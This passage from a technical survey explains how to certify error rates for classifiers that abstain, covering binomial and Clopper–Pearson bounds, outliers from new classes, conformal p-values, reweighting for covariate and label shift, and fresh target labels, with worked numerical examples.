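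With 300 accepted points, no mistakes and δ = 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. One mistake would raise it to about 1.6%.

This calculation applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If the engineer tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the selection favours thresholds that had few errors by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.25% for each threshold, the bound for 300 error-free points is 2%, and a bound of 1% requires nearly 600 such points.

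Another method tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, so each test can use the full 5% error probability. However, an early failure leaves all later thresholds untested. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest threshold failed although later ones would have passed.

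Some practitioners choose the most lenient threshold whose error on the calibration set is within the target, without computing an upper confidence bound on that error. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this with 200 calibration points and a 5% target. The error on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. When they chose thresholds using a Clopper–Pearson bound, the error never exceeded the target, but the classifier accepted less than 1% of points, because 200 calibration points are too few to certify a 5% error rate after a correction for 200 candidate thresholds.

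Hoeffding's inequality works for any losses between 0 and 1, but for 300 error-free points it gives a bound of 7.1%, seven times the binomial one. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 calibration points, Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify even a 10% error rate for a perfect detector, whereas the binomial bound needs only 73 error-free points to do so.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for the uncorrected rule. The rule's error stays close to the target α on average over calibration sets, if removing one calibration point barely moves the threshold. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one of n + 1 points is removed. Accepted mistakes, as a share of all points, then exceed α times the coverage by at most 2 max(α, 1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1), where E[K] is the average of K. With α =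 5%, n = 1,000 and an average K of 2, the excess is at most 0.38%. At 80% coverage, this allows an error of 5% + 0.38%/0.8 ≈ 5.5% among accepted predictions. The paper's corollary omits the division by coverage, which makes it slightly too strong. The average guarantee is compatible with Zhou and Wang's results, since a rule's error can be close to the target on average and still exceed it on half of the calibration sets.

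### A certificate on CIFAR-10

*ShiftGuard*, a small study from November 2026, applied this procedure to a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using up to 1,000 calibration images. Five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes gave 315 rules to correct for, so δ was 5%/315, or about 0.016%, per rule.

The best entropy threshold for a 5% target accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, including 15 mistakes. The observed error was 1.8%, and the bound was 4.03%. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the same counts would have given a bound of about 2.7%. On the 10,000 test images, the threshold accepted 84.8% of predictions, and 2.05% of these were wrong.

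The table gives the share of test images accepted under a certified 5% error rate. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its predicted class.

| Calibration images | Softmax | Entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | 70.8% | None certified |
| 500 | 80.4% | 80.6% | None certified |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 62.0% |

The bound is valid for any score, but a score that ranks mistakes poorly leaves more mistakes among the accepted points, so fewer thresholds qualify. The study did not include the margin, which would probably have done about as well as the softmax because the two scores are closely related when there are only ten classes.

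A much lower error rate would have been hard to certify, because with 315 rules, a bound of 1% requires at least 871 accepted images with no mistakes. All the images were clean, and the paper states that it did not test any shift and that its name is not evidence of shift detection.

### What outliers do to a certified error rate

Suppose an engineer has certified an error rate of r among accepted source points, and the threshold accepts a share c of source points. The target then turns out to contain a share p of new-class outliers, and the threshold accepts a share b of them. Every accepted outlier is a mistake, so the error rate among accepted points is

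[(1 − p)cr + pb] / [(1 − p)c + pb].

With p = 10%, c = 95%, r = 1% and b = 60%, the error on accepted points rises from 1% to 7.5%. Out of 1,000 target points, 900 are cats and dogs. The classifier accepts 855 of them and mislabels about 9 of those. It also accepts 60 of the 100 aeroplanes, which makes about 69 mistakes among 915 accepted points. The certificate for cats and dogs is still correct, but most of the mistakes are on aeroplanes.

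To restore a bound, the engineer needs an upper limit on p, since a limit on b alone is not enough. If the engineer assumes the worst case, in which the threshold accepts every outlier, a 10% limit on p alone gives a bound of 11.4%.

Limiting both the outliers' share of the target and the fraction of them that the threshold accepts gives a tighter bound. To keep the error at or below 5% in the example, the threshold can accept at most 36% of outliers if they make up 10% of the target. If it accepts 60% of them, they can make up at most 6.25% of the target. If they make up less than 3.8%, the error stays below 5% whatever their margins are.

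An upper bound on b, the fraction of outliers the threshold accepts, requires a sample of outliers. If the threshold accepts 60 of 100 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the 95% upper bound on b is about 68%, and the error bound rises to 8.3%. This bound on b does not cover other kinds of outlier, such as boats.

Unlabelled target data help somewhat, because the engineer can use them to measure coverage on the target. If the target's non-outliers are like the source, this coverage is (1 − p)c + pb, which is 91.5% in the example. An engineer who knows that p is 10% can work out that b is 60%. Without p, the same coverage would also fit a target with 3.7% outliers, all rejected, and an error of 1%, or a target with 50% outliers, 88% of them accepted, and an error of 49%.

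The labelled data can sometimes be used to estimate p. If 20 classes appear exactly once among 1,000 labelled points, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next point belongs to an unseen class is 20/1,000, or 2%. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) builds statistical tests for unseen classes on this idea. These tests assume that new classes appear at the same rate in use as during data collection. If the labelled data contain only cats and dogs, with many photographs of each, the estimate is zero even if photographs of aeroplanes later appear in use.

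### Conformal p-values

A test for outliers may seem to provide the missing limit on b, but the usual statistical guarantee for such tests concerns c. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new point's score with the scores of n calibration points from the source. For the margin, the p-value is

(1 + the number of calibration margins at or below the new one) / (n + 1).

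Suppose there are 99 calibration points and a new image has a wider margin than only three of them. Its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If the image comes from the source, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its p-value has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. Flagging every point with a p-value of 0.05 or less flags 5% of source points on average, so the average c is 95%.

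The calculation does not use outliers. If an aeroplane has a margin typical of a cat, its p-value is about 0.5 and the test accepts it. The guarantee would be just as valid if the score were a random number for every input, even though the test would then miss 95% of outliers.

The 5% rate is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. With 99 calibration points, about one engineer in 20 would get a threshold that flags more than 9% of source points. Bates and colleagues therefore give adjusted p-values that, with a probability the user chooses, are valid for the engineer's own calibration set.

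If an engineer tests many points, the p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of flagged points that come from the source, say to 10%. That would be a large improvement on the earlier benchmark example, in which only about 30% of flags were correct, but the procedure may achieve it by flagging very few points.

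The dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test of whether a whole batch is free of outliers. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

### Certified thresholds on unfamiliar groups and tasks

Zhou and Wang also measured how often certified thresholds fail when the test data contain groups missing from the calibration data. They simulated six groups of differing difficulty and allowed each certificate a 10% chance of failure. When the calibration and test data both contained all six groups, the error at thresholds chosen with a Clopper–Pearson bound exceeded its target in at most 1% of trials. When three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data, the error exceeded a 10% target in 27% of trials and a 20% target in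 30%.

In a test on detecting AI-generated images, whether the threshold met its 20% target depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from the calibration set. The threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, but it failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. A certificate for a mixture covers only the average error over that mixture, so low error on easy groups can offset high error on a hard one.

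A cautious engineer might certify a separate threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% target, this reduced failures from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This approach also provides no guarantee for a group that is harder than any in the calibration set.

Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options. They calibrated on ordinary tasks and two shifted ones, then ran 27 tests on nine other shifted datasets. When they thresholded the highest probability from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the error exceeded the 10% target in 15 tests. With a learned score that combined this probability with the entropy, the margin and the number of options, it exceeded the target in five. They suggest that one threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different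 numbers of options. A better score can make a certificate fail less often under shift, but they state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

They also removed the correct option from some questions, so that every remaining answer was wrong, as every available label is for a new-class point. Their full system with Qwen3-0.6B abstained on only 40% of these questions, so b was 60%.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

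Under covariate shift, calibration data from the source can still be useful. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the source and half the target. Night photographs are then five times as common in the target as in the source, and daytime photographs are 5/9 as common. The engineer can weight each calibration point by its density ratio. If the classifier accepts the same share of daytime and night photographs, and is wrong on 0.5% of the accepted daytime ones and 5% of the accepted night ones, its error among accepted points is 0.95% on the source and 2.75% on the target.

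*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration point with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Out of 1,000 photographs, this keeps all 100 taken at night and about 100 of the 900 taken by day. The roughly 200 photographs kept behave like a sample from the target, so the binomial bound applies to them. Park and colleagues certify sets of possible labels instead of accepted predictions, but rejection sampling works for both.

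However, the calibration set shrinks by a factor equal to the largest weight. If the classifier accepted all 1,000 photographs and made no mistakes, the 95% bound would be 0.3% without a shift and 1.5% with the remaining 200.

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep every calibration point and multiply its loss by its weight. To test whether the error among accepted points is at most α, they use a loss of 1 for an accepted mistake, 0 for an accepted correct prediction and α for a rejection. Rejected points then cannot move the average from one side of α to the other, so the weighted average is at most α exactly when the error among accepted target points is at most α. The binomial bound doesn't apply because the weighted losses are not all 0 or 1, so they use a bound that holds for any bounded loss.

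The method was tested on fraud detection, with a 5% limit on false alarms. Without weights, the false alarm rate for one group of clients was twice the limit. With weights, the rate was within the limit for two of the three groups and about 0.25 percentage points above it for the third. Direct weighting also missed less fraud than rejection sampling.

Bai and Jin's *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses weighted calibration data to compute a number E for each target point, so that the loss times E averages at most 1. If a classifier accepted only points with E of at least 100, its accepted mistakes would make up at most 1% of all target points on average.

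All these methods assume covariate shift. When Almeida and colleagues moved an image classifier between photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles, the error exceeded its limit for four of six targets, with or without weights. They conclude that the covariate shift assumption did not hold.

The source must also produce every kind of input found in the target. If the target includes aeroplanes and the source does not, aeroplanes have infinite weight, but there are no calibration photographs of them to weight. Even finite weights can be too large to give a useful bound. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound whose sampling term grows in proportion to the largest weight.

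Engineers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled source and target data. Park and colleagues allow for errors in these estimates by finding an interval for each weight and using the worst case within the intervals. The intervals are valid only if the densities are smooth enough, and Almeida and colleagues point out that there is no guidance on how to set the smoothness constant.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Their certificate must cover both a maximum error among accepted points and a minimum coverage on the target, since a classifier can keep its error low by answering almost nothing. If the engineer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both for every such shift, however much data there is, because the weights can vary between nearby inputs in ways that no sample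 reveals. Certification is possible if the inputs fall into preset groups and every input in a group has the same weight.

In their simulations, the method issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 settings with known weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. No certificate was wrong. They also calibrated a question-answering system on Wikipedia articles and applied the method to news articles, where it certified no threshold.

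### Changed class frequencies

If only the class proportions change, each class has just one weight to estimate. Suppose the source has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the classifier says "cat" for 90% of cats and 20% of dogs. If it says "cat" for 34% of target images, the share s of cats in the target satisfies 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.34, so s is 20%. The weights are then 0.4 for cats and 1.6 for dogs. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) puts an interval around each weight and applies rejection sampling with the worst-case weights in those intervals, as Park and colleagues do for inputs.

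This correction also assumes that there are no new classes. Suppose 10% of the target images are aeroplanes, all of which the classifier labels "cat", and the rest are split equally between cats and dogs. The classifier labels 59.5% of the images "cat". The equation then gives a share of 56% cats, although the true share is 45%, and nothing in the calculation indicates that a class is missing.

*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, by Han, Xu and Guan, allows for new classes by treating the target data as a reweighted mixture of the known classes plus some outliers. The method returns a set of possible labels for each point, which is empty if the point looks like none of the known classes. For a point from a known class, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − 2α. The paper gives no such guarantee for outliers, but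 the method detected more of them than its competitors did in experiments.

### Out-of-scope requests and fresh labels

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared several repairs using classifiers that identify what a user is asking for. The thresholds were certified for a precision of 0.90, meaning that at most 10% of accepted predictions are wrong. When the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intended categories, rose to 30%, precision fell to 0.753, so about a quarter of accepted predictions were wrong.

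Rejection sampling with the exact ratio of out-of-scope to ordinary requests restored precision to 0.935, with a coverage of 0.455. When a model estimated the ratios, coverage rose to 0.687, but precision was only 0.867, below the target. This method could restore precision because the calibration data already contained labelled out-of-scope requests, which only needed more weight. It would not have worked for kinds of request missing from that data.

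They then left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident correct predictions into errors, to simulate a change in the right answers. Every density ratio is then 1, so reweighting has no effect. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the problem, as in the example of the discs that swapped places.

Fresh labels from the target can give a valid error bound under any of these shifts, if they come from a random sample of the inputs the classifier now receives. The sample will contain aeroplanes in roughly their current proportion, and each one accepted counts as a mistake, so the engineer doesn't need to know p, b or any density ratio. If 75 of 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions is about 9% for a preset threshold. The bound also survives the repeated-mistake argument, because a target full of copies of one mislabelled photograph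 would yield a sample full of them too.

After a mild change in the right answers, Priye and colleagues used fresh labels to restore precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. When the change was twice as large, they could not certify any threshold. Labels make it possible to measure the error rate but do not improve the classifier, and a threshold can remove confident mistakes only by also rejecting confident correct predictions.

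The number of labels needed depends mainly on how far the true error is below the limit being certified. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error is 5%, an engineer needs 179 labelled accepted predictions for an 80% chance of certifying a limit of 10%. Certifying 50 user groups at once takes 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error is 9%.

The new certificate is valid only until the target changes again, and a change can go unnoticed for a long time. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of the outcomes changed, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.
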